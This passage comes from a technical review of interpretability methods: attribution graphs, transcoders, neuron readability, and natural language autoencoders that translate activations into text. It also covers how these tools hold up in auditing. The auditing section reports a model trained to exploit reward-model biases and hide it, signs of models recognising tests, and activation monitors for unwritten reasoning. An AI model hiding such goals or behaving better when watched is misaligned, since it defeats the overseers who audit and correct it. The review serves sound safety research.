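prediction = W₂z + b₂

Here h is an activation, z is a list of feature values, and f makes every value zero or positive. Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to make the prediction accurate while keeping most values in z at zero. If the network predicts h itself, it is a sparse autoencoder. A transcoder instead predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature can contribute to the output of its own MLP layer and all later ones.

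The list z is often at least 32 times as long as h, but it is still an incomplete record. These are the results for the largest transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues trained:

| Model | Features in total | Active features per token | Normalized reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

The graph includes an "error node" for whatever the features miss, so that features plus error exactly equal the original output. But nobody can interpret an error node, and the graph does not show what produced it. In one test, Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not tell what triggered the refusal.

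### A replacement for the model

The replacement model uses the features in place of the MLP layers. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on text where the original 18-layer model had predicted the next token correctly, but with less than 80% confidence. With 10 million features, the replacement model predicted the same token 50% of the time. Small errors add up because each layer works with the imperfect output of the layers before it.

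To study a particular prompt, the researchers add the errors back in and fix the attention patterns at their values from the original run. The replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original model. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it does not show whether the two models reach the output in the same way.

Fixing the attention patterns also removes part of the explanation. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" back to the "B" in the question. It did not show how the model recognized 1945 as the correct year, because that step depended on attention.

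A more informative test makes the same change in both models and compares the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalized squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs were better at ranking effects. When the researchers switched off features in the original model, the effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph assigned.

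Cross-layer features can also hide intermediate steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a transcoder with separate features for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version replaced that chain with features in the first layer. It also left out a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. If the original model contains that loop, the shorter cross-layer graph is less faithful to the model.

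### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. Two scores measure how much of the graph the features explain. Completeness is the share of the input to each node that comes from features or the prompt instead of error nodes, with influential nodes weighted more heavily. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that an analyst can trace all the way back to the prompt through features.

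The replacement score is usually lower than completeness because the unexplained share grows with each step along a path. If features explain 80% of the input at each of two successive steps, they explain only 64% of the whole path. For one prompt, the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The version with separate features for each layer, which tends to produce longer paths, had scores of 0.78 and 0.37.

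Pruning lowers both scores because deleted nodes count as errors. Ameisen and colleagues give these results for a prompt that asks for an acronym:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Neither score covers inactive features, which the graph excludes by default, but these features can matter. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. When Haiku makes up facts about someone, the analyst needs to know why those features stayed inactive.

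### Merging and naming

A pruned graph often still contains hundreds of features, so analysts merge some of them by hand. For example, a research model smaller than Haiku completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG." Three of its features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts and with different capitalization. Ameisen and colleagues merge them because only the initial "D" matters for this prompt and all three promote the same later features.

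This reasoning is close to the abstract invariance condition of Xia and Bareinboim, which requires merged values to have the same downstream effects. But the reasoning applies to only one prompt. If the task were to copy the word with its original capitalization, the same group would contain features with different effects.

In practice, the researchers also use a looser standard. They generally want the features in a supernode to promote each other and to push later features in the same direction, though not by the same amount. Some features also have other roles. One feature in a supernode for Michael Jordan and other celebrities responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan's name.

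Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how coherent their supernodes were. They also chose not to measure how much of the output their final diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out "boring" but necessary parts, such as features that indicate a math problem. The completeness scores therefore apply to the pruned graph, not to the simpler diagram that most readers see.

Names introduce further errors. Addition is a rare case where researchers can check a name fully, because they can run the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Ameisen and colleagues found that one feature responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Judging by examples of text, they had thought it represented all sums ending in 5. A reader who trusted that name would wrongly expect the feature to respond to 7 + 8 as well. They expect such mistakes to be more common for subjects where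 no complete check is possible.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the method to study how Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin." The model might first identify the state as Texas, or it might rely on a memorized link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contained both routes. In one, features for Dallas activated a supernode named "Texas," which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin." The other was a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. After naming the supernodes, the researchers tested them in the original model:

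- When they inhibited the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals.
- When they inhibited the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.
- When they inhibited "Texas" and activated "California" features, which they had found using the same sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento."

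The third test is good evidence for the intermediate step. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so a model that relied only on the memorized link would have kept answering "Austin." The test resembles an interchange intervention, except that the researchers inserted selected features, at a strength they chose, instead of a complete recorded activation.

It does not show that every feature in the supernode belongs there. Suppose the supernode has two features whose contributions to the score for "Austin" add up to 10. Removing both gives the same result in all of these cases:

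| Contributions of features A and B | Effect of removing both | Removing A | Removing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 and +5 | −10 | −5 | −5 |
| +10 and 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| +14 and −4 | −10 | −14 | +4 |

A group named "Texas" might contain two features, one representing Texas as a state and the other its cities or its politics. The name would fit whether both features support the model's answer, one has no effect, or one works against it. The graph predicts a separate effect for each feature, but Ameisen and colleagues note that tests of whole groups, or supernodes, are too coarse to check such detailed predictions.

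In these tests, the researchers inhibited features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value, although features are never negative in a normal run. Some swaps with features for places other than US states changed the answer only when the intervention was stronger. The tests therefore show that the supernode can control the answer, but they give a poor estimate of how much it normally contributes.

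The Dallas prompt was also a favorable example. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Automatic grouping with probe prompts

Analyzing one graph by hand can take an experienced researcher about two hours. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, November 2025) automates much of this work. A language model writes variations of the original prompt, such as the same sentence about a different state. The program records how each feature responds to them, then sorts the features by fixed rules. For example, it labels a feature as a detector for a word if the feature peaks on that word in at least 80% of the variations. It labels a feature in a later layer as a "say X" feature, one that promotes a particular next word, if the feature peaks mainly on words like "is".

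Birardi tested the method on five prompts using Gemma-2-2B, Google's small language model. Average completeness fell from 0.90 for the full graph to 0.83 for the selected part, and the replacement score fell from 0.70 to 0.54. Birardi argues that the lower replacement score reflects greater abstraction, not a loss of explanatory power. By definition, however, a lower score means that the selected features account for less of the path from prompt to output.

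These scores do not measure the quality of the grouping. When Birardi sorted the same 39 features in three different ways, the scores hardly changed, because they depend on which features an analyst keeps and not on how the analyst merges them. Birardi also compared how similarly the features within a group responded to the variations. The similarity was 0.762 for the new method and 0.130 for a standard clustering method. This comparison covers only one prompt, and it favors the new method because that method's rules sort features by their responses to the same variations.

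The 2025 paper did not test the effects of changing features. A later version, Birardi and Paulo's *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, adds 45,596 interventions that swap one entity for another. The named supernodes changed the output as predicted in all four areas of factual knowledge tested. This is direct evidence of what the groups do, which similarity scores cannot provide.

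### Language models as annotators

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) use a simpler method. A language model, GPT-5 mini, describes each feature from examples of text that activate it. It then uses the descriptions to sort the features into supernodes, and names each group. This costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a large one.

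The researchers tested the method on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. In 97 cases, the method produced a supernode for the right state or country. In two of the other three, it missed the relevant features, and in the third, the pruned graph contained no relevant features.

Finding a group with the right name doesn't show that the group affects the model's answer. The annotator was also given the question, so it could have inferred the name "Texas" from that. Patel and colleagues therefore changed the groups' activations in Gemma-2-2B. Switching a group off lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling its activation raised it. Like the Dallas experiment, this tested whole groups.

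They also used 15 existing graphs to compare readability with that of supernodes made by people. In one test, a language model read a description of a supernode and had to pick which one of ten features belonged to it. In the other, it had to pick the five texts out of ten that activated features in the supernode.

| Supernodes | Features per group | Correct feature | Correct texts |
|---|---|---|---|
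| Random | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Made by people | 4.9 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 4.0 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, all features | 26.4 | 93.4% | 83.2% |

The largest groups scored highest for picking features, which would be surprising if the score measured precision. The wrong answers may explain this, because they came from features left out of every group. When the method had sorted all the features, those left over were mostly irrelevant and easy to reject. People grouped far fewer features, so some of the wrong answers used to test their groups were probably closely related to the right one.

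Neither score depends on what a feature does to the output. The annotator is also given only descriptions of the features, not the connections between features, so it can't check whether the features it merges have similar effects. Patel and colleagues found that on arithmetic problems, the annotator's labels were too coarse to capture structure that earlier research had established.

### Feature splitting

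How much grouping the analyst must do depends on the size of the dictionary, the full set of features that a sparse autoencoder or transcoder can use. A larger dictionary often divides one feature into several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. A small dictionary might have one feature for Texas, and a larger one separate features for its cities, its government and its sports teams.

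Ameisen and colleagues looked for a feature that makes Haiku say "during." They wrote 12 prompts that the model completed with that word, but no single feature was active for all of them, and features became less general as the dictionary grew. A narrow feature can also replace a broader one on some inputs, which researchers call feature absorption. For example, a feature for US cities might respond to every city except New York and Los Angeles, because those two have their own features.

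Two supernodes with the same name can contain different features. An analyst who labels a group "say 'during'" in two graphs may conclude that the model uses the same mechanism in both, even if the groups share few features.

Splitting also makes it hard to argue that any one dictionary has the correct level of detail. A larger dictionary reconstructs more of the model's activity than a smaller one, but it needs more manual grouping, which requires the analyst to decide which differences to ignore. Whether a difference matters depends on the output being explained, so the same "Texas" features might safely form one group for a question about capitals but not for one about sports. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that researchers need a hierarchy of features at several levels. Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from decomposing models completely as its main goal, and Lindsey's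 *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) lists research at different levels of abstraction among the team's new directions.

### Are neurons already readable?

If neurons were readable, researchers would not need to replace them with learned features, and there would be no reconstruction error. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that neurons are largely readable. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and earlier helped develop methods for studying individual neurons at OpenAI.

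The essay reexamines the evidence that had persuaded many researchers, including Cammarata, that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. A famous example is a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape found in both. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer seemed interpretable at first, but Cammarata reports that 99% to 100% are easy to interpret when the network has later improvements to its architecture and the same size and training data.

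Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a Goodfire technical paper supporting the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested a model that uses only some of its components, called experts, for each token. Keeping only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts, or about 7.8%, raised the model's prediction loss by just 2.9%.

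That result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 models and measured how many neurons each needed to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about 20 times as many per token as the smallest. A larger model may therefore be sparser by this measure and still give an analyst much more to read.

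*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from a fellowship program at Anthropic, examines what neurons contribute as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to text about a password-cracking program and to text about the Bible. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes the name "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure concerns neurons' outputs, so it is compatible with the older finding that many neurons respond to unrelated inputs.

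Researchers disagree about how neurons compare with learned features. After setting weak neuron activations to zero, Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons on both interpretability and reconstruction. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons were as sparse as sparse autoencoder features, and built a method for tracing circuits using neurons. The studies made different comparisons, so both results can be correct.

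Some researchers reject the broader claim. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, put the share of leading models' internal processes that researchers understand at under 0.01%. The experiments by Goodfire and by Shone and Dunlap, which appeared a month later, partly answer Potts but do not address Hilton's point.

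Analysts would also have to group neurons, even if each one were readable. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact. To explain briefly how a model recalls that Austin is the capital of Texas, an analyst would still have to leave out weakly active neurons, merge the others into groups and name each group.

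## How much of an activation survives translation into words?

An analyst who traces learned features has to merge and name them before anyone else can read the result. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead translates a whole activation directly into a few short paragraphs of English. A second network then tries to reconstruct the activation from the text alone, which gives a measure of how much was lost. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) presented the method, and Sviatoslav Chalnev independently developed a similar one. The texts preserve most of the variance in an activation, but a text can do so even when most of its claims are false.

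### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models, both made from the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h in the place where it would normally receive a word, and writes a text z. The reconstructor reads z without access to h and predicts the activation. Training minimizes the average squared error:

loss = E[‖h − R(z)‖²]

The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression, which moves its prediction, R(z), closer to h. The verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that lead to a smaller error.

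An activation of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, contains 3,584 numbers, and an NLA's text is under 500 tokens long, which means many activations can produce the same text. Because the verbalizer's word choice is partly random, one activation can also produce several texts. The translation is therefore not strictly a map, but the activations compatible with a text act as its preimage, with some more likely than others.

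The loss doesn't require z to be readable, so the two models could develop a code that people can't read. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent this in two ways.

The first is a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. These lists are guesses based on the text, since nobody knows what the activations contain. The verbalizer learns to write the lists from the activations at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the lists. After the warm start, the fraction of variance explained is 0.3 to 0.4.

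The second is a Kullback–Leibler penalty during reinforcement learning, which discourages the verbalizer from moving far from the style it learned in the warm start. The fraction of variance explained reaches 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training. It rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each gain of the same size takes more steps than the last.

The researchers tested whether the finished texts contained a private code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. Each change reduced the variance explained only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mainly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

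### What auditors found with it

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the answer was in Russian, and the NLA's texts referred to Russian even before the prompt mentioned vodka. This made the researchers suspect faulty training data, and they then found examples where the prompt had been translated into English but the response was still in the original language.

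In a harder test, researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known biases in the system that scores its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent acting as auditor then had to find the motive behind dozens of the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that auditors with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, while auditors without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

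That is a clear improvement, although most audits still failed. The result also depended on the layer. Explanations from an NLA for a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned the scoring biases, but those from NLAs for a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned only individual habits. The verbalizer also started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained information about the biases, and some of what it wrote may have come from those weights rather than the activation.

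Auditors also want to know whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, since it might behave better in a test than in real use. Anthropic reports signs of this in the NLA's texts for 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and for less than 1% of real conversations. The figure was 16% in a test of destructive behavior while coding, although the model never mentioned a test in its own output.

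Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took explanations at 50 random points in each response and counted the response if any of them referred to an evaluation, so these percentages do not measure how strongly a model suspects a test. They checked the measure by making prompts more realistic and by pushing the model's activations toward or away from recognizing a test, and the percentages generally moved in the expected direction. Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that an activation that only registers an artificial-looking prompt would respond the same way. The checks show that something in the model distinguishes tests from real use, but they do not show that "it believes this is a test" is the right description.

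### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

An edit to the text can test whether its content has any connection to the model's behavior. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it." The model usually ended the second line with "rabbit," and the NLA's text for the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers then took these steps:

1. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese."
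2. They ran the reconstructor on both the original and the edited text.
3. They subtracted the first reconstruction from the second, which gave a direction from rabbit to mouse.
4. They added this direction, at a chosen strength, to the model's real activation at the line break.

The edit worked about half the time. When it was strong enough, the line ended in "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit," but some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat."

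Adding a direction leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, including whatever the text failed to capture. Replacing the activation with one reconstructed from the edited text removes those details, and on Opus 4.6 this did not change the rhyme. On Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse". That experiment used an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the planning, so the failure on Opus may reflect the choice of layer as much as the quality of the text.

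The direction might also have made the word "mouse" more likely in general, without affecting a plan. Another experiment avoids this problem because its edit did not mention any particular answer. A system prompt rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and Opus almost always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and added the resulting direction, Opus gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random direction. However, the original behavior was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

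### Why most of the variance may not be enough

The fraction of variance explained weights each part of an activation by how much it varies, regardless of what the model does with it. Suppose an activation has two parts. One is 3 or −3, depending on the topic, and the other is 1 or −1, depending on whether the model is about to refuse a request. If all four combinations are equally common, the variances are 9 and 1.

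| What the text records | Variance of the activation explained | Refusals predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Topic only | 90% | 50% (chance) |
| Refusal only | 10% | 100% |

Training that rewards reconstruction favors the first text, but an auditor needs the second. The comparison of ICE and FACE showed the same problem with images, since the method that reproduced activations best was the least accurate at reproducing predictions.

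In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor to predict activations of Qwen3-8B from the last 12 tokens of the text the model had been reading, without any explanation. It explained 64% of the variance. One of their natural language autoencoders reached about 80%, with explanations that often quoted the source text. Reconstruction can therefore score well without offering much insight into the model, since a short quotation that the analyst already has is enough to explain 64% of the variance.

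They also tracked several abilities over 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. All improved during the first 100. After that, the explanations became worse at revealing how the model might have solved a math problem and when an author had written, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may have replaced information useful for auditing with information that helped more with reconstruction. Other abilities, such as revealing a secret word that a model had learned to conceal, kept improving for most of training.

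### Confabulation

Some claims in NLA explanations are false. Anthropic shows an explanation that attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a poem prompt that did not contain it. A specific claim like this, which the source does not support, is called a confabulation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in the explanations of neighboring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

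In September, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) reported a less favorable result in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. They had a language model split each explanation into separate claims and check each claim against the text the target model had read. For example, a text about the singer Jonn Hart gave his real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly referred to a real name but gave three different ones, all wrong.

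These are their results for the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models:

| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the explanation they occupy | Source properties identified | True continuation picked from ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
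| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

The last two columns show how well a language model could answer questions about the source using only the explanation. A mostly false explanation can still help, because the model can tell from three invented names that the source concerns someone's name.

Lek and colleagues also trained new NLAs for three models with the original method. As reconstruction improved, the explanations got better at distinguishing similar sources, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book," but they also contained more false claims and writing defects. An index combining these two problems correlated with the fraction of variance explained at 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus, another open model. These results show that a rising reconstruction score is not a sign of more truthful text, but they do not prove that better reconstruction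 causes confabulation, since all these quantities changed over the course of the same training.

The check compares claims with the input text, not with the model's computation. A correct claim that the model plans to end a line with "rabbit" could be counted as unsupported because the word has not yet appeared. A claim can also match the input even if the activation contains none of that information. The figures therefore measure how often explanations misdescribe the input. The rate of errors about the model's computation remains unknown, and there is no transcript of that computation to check against.

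### A true description that earns no reward

Lek and colleagues identify a weakness in the reward itself. Suppose an activation points right, left, up or down with equal probability:

(1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1)

A text that contains only the word "horizontal" is true whenever the activation points right or left. It rules out two of the four directions, so it supplies one of the two bits needed to identify the direction. But the reconstructor has to return a single vector of length 1. If it returns "right," the squared error is 0 when the activation points right and 4 when it points left, which averages 2. If it returns "up," the error is 2 in both cases. The best average error without any text is also 2, so "horizontal" does not reduce the average error.

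In general, for activations and predictions of length 1, the smallest average error for a text z is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the mean of all the activations compatible with z. Right and left cancel out, so their mean is zero, as is the mean of all four directions. Allowing predictions of any length would not help, because the best guess would then be (0, 0) with or without the text.

Lek and colleagues' remedy, Flow-NLA, trains the reconstructor to model the whole range of activations compatible with a text instead of a single best guess. The reconstructor receives the text together with a noisy version of the activation,

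x = a·h + b·ε

where ε is random noise and a² + b² = 1. Its task is to remove the noise. The text is now useful if it rules out activations that the noisy version leaves possible.

For instance, let a be 0.8 and b be 0.6, and suppose the true activation points right but the noisy version is (0.5, 0.5), halfway between right and up. Without the text, right and up are each about 45% likely, and the best estimate is (0.40, 0.40), with a squared error of 0.52. The word "horizontal" rules out up and down, so right becomes 90% likely, the best estimate is (0.80, 0), and the error falls to 0.04. Flow-NLA adds up such errors over many noise levels. In the four-direction example, its reward for "horizontal" is about one bit higher than for an uninformative text, which matches the information the word supplies.

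The researchers compared Flow-NLA with NLAs they had trained themselves using the original method. The last two columns give a score out of 100 for predicting from the explanation whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification.

| Target model | Unsupported claims, original | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Predicting the response, original | Predicting the response, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
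| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 74.9 | 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 82.4 | 84.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 73.6 | 69.6 |

Flow-NLA made fewer unsupported claims for every model, though most of its claims were still unsupported. Its accuracy on questions about the source changed by no more than about one percentage point, and it was somewhat worse at predicting the response of two of the three models. The four-direction example does not explain the drop in unsupported claims, because it shows that the old reward ignores some true information, not that the new one penalizes false information. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that Flow-NLA can still reward unsupported wording.

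### Identifying an activation without describing it

According to Šekrst and Geld, even a perfect reconstruction would not show whether an explanation is true. They imagine an explanation with two claims. The first is that the activation responds to apologetic words such as "sorry," and the second is that it represents the model's decision to break bad news gently. If the first claim is enough for the reconstructor to recover the activation, as it may be, an analyst could delete the second without affecting the score. Replacing the second with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction.

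The first part identifies the activation, and the second describes its role. A description can be accurate enough to identify an activation without capturing the activation's role. Testing the described role requires an intervention, such as swapping "Texas" for "California" in the Dallas experiment.

An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues bears on this objection but does not settle it. When they deleted single claims from explanations, deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But deleting false claims on a related subject also did more harm than deleting unrelated false ones. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the reconstructor responds to closeness in meaning, and that true claims help because they are usually the closest. The deleted claims were all about the input text, so the experiment did not test any description of a role.

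*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured how well the reconstructor separates true accounts from false ones, using a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and 40 conversations. For each conversation, the reconstructor turned the NLA's own explanation and several rival accounts into activations. An account won if its reconstruction was closer to the model's real activation.

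The original explanation won all 320 comparisons against explanations of other conversations. It won only 56% to 64% of comparisons against copies of itself in which one, two or four claims had been altered, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright." Chance is 50%. With a single altered claim, the original won 60.2% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval, from 47% to 73%, includes chance.

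The reconstructor was more sensitive to a change of wording than to a change of fact. Changing one claim in an explanation increased the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation by 0.06 degrees on average, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. Using an explanation of a different conversation increased it by about 24 degrees.

Denamganaï had to assume that the original explanations were true, which is doubtful because Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of the claims in the released explanations for this model were unsupported or contradicted. If a claim was already false before it was altered, the test compared two false accounts, and the result should be near 50%. The true success rate could therefore be higher. The test also covered only claims about the conversation, which a person could check by reading it.

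Denamganaï cites an experiment by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner that does not depend on this assumption. They gave one NLA a normal warm start and trained another to begin with implausible claims. Reinforcement learning for reconstruction then did little to correct the implausible start. The two NLAs ended up explaining nearly the same share of the variance, 0.70 and 0.68, but a language model judged 7.6% of the first NLA's claims plausible and only 0.7% of the second's.

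Šekrst and Geld propose that NLAs report identifying claims separately from describing claims, and mark a description as a hypothesis until it has passed an intervention test. The method for turning a rabbit into a mouse could provide such tests with little effort. An analyst would edit the claim about an activation's role, reconstruct an activation from each version of the text, and check whether the difference between them changes the model's behavior as the claim predicts.

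### Improving the explanations

In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing tried to make NLAs more useful. Their version reads activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a weighted summary of earlier positions in the text. After the usual training, a short extra phase uses a language model to reward true claims and penalize false ones. The new version beat the standard NLA on most of their tests, and the extra phase made checkable claims substantially more accurate.

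When the researchers instead rewarded accuracy throughout training, the NLA learned to be vague. For an announcement by a university's Korean language program, it described an "academic event or presentation" involving "Korean language or cultural participation." A vague explanation is true of many more activations, so the NLA can gain accuracy by distinguishing fewer of them. The judge also ignored claims about the model's inner state, which it could not check, so the extra phase gives no direct reason to trust those claims more.

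The explanations can still reveal information that a model would not give when asked. Qwen3-8B was usually better at guessing an author's age group, native language or historical period from NLA explanations than from the author's own text. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so a stronger model could infer this information without the explanations.

Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B misleading hints and tested whether the NLA's explanations showed which wrong answers the hints had caused. Neither longer training nor the new design improved the results beyond the early gains. They cite a study by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, which found that NLAs and several other tools did not help predict whether an edited prompt would change a model's behavior any better than reading the transcript alone. The activations may contain little information about what the model would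 have done with a different prompt.

Another obstacle is that an NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore consider it impractical to explain every token in a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing trained a version that can explain the average of up to 256 neighboring activations. Averaging made it easier to detect invented facts that spanned many tokens, until the averaged span grew longer than the invented passage. But it made secret words harder to detect, because they showed up mainly at a single position and the average diluted them.

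Despite these limits, the need for tools that read activations is growing. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that Anthropic's interpretability team considers it increasingly urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads only the written reasoning can miss more of what leads to an answer.

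## Is some loss unavoidable?

The losses measured so far are for particular explanations, such as one set of concepts or one natural language autoencoder. For a fixed map, the variance within preimages gives the smallest possible error, but a different map might allow a smaller one. Researchers have also asked whether a model can be so complex that every short explanation of it must be wrong somewhere. Answering this requires a measure of an explanation's length that doesn't depend on writing style.

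### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. One million repetitions of "01" have a low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. Two million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about two million bits, because without a pattern to exploit, the program has to contain the whole sequence. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. No program can compute the complexity of every object, so researchers use it in proofs but seldom try to measure it.

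*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) applies this measure to models. A model is a function f that assigns an output to every input, and an explanation is a simpler function g that approximates f. The model's complexity, K(f), is the length of the shortest program that gives the same output as f on every input. It depends on what the model computes, not on its size, so a network with a billion parameters that adds two numbers perfectly has the same complexity as the ordinary rule for addition.

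### Why a shorter explanation must differ somewhere

Rao's complexity gap theorem concerns explanations that are simpler than the model. If K(g) is less than K(f), there is at least one input for which g and f give different outputs. The proof is short:

1. Suppose g and f give the same output on every input.
2. Then the shortest program for g also computes f.
3. K(f) therefore cannot be larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

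Rao requires g to be shorter by some constant, but the argument works without it if both programs use the same language.

The theorem implies that every explanation simpler than the model has a nonzero worst-case error, meaning its largest error on any input. If the model answers yes or no, the explanation must give a different answer on at least one input, but if the model outputs a number, the error may be too small to matter. For example, an explanation that rounds every risk score to the nearest thousandth of a point may be wrong for most applicants, but never by more than 0.0005 points.

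### Errors on inputs that never occur

Rao claims that the average error must also be above zero. This is true if every possible input has some chance of occurring, but it fails when the data leave some inputs out.

Suppose a model has 20 yes-or-no features, which allow 1,048,576 combinations. It outputs 0 when the first feature is "no." Otherwise, it looks up the output in a table of 524,288 random zeros and ones, so its complexity is at least about 524,000 bits. If the first feature is always "no" in the data, the explanation "the output is always 0" has an average error of zero and takes only a few bits.

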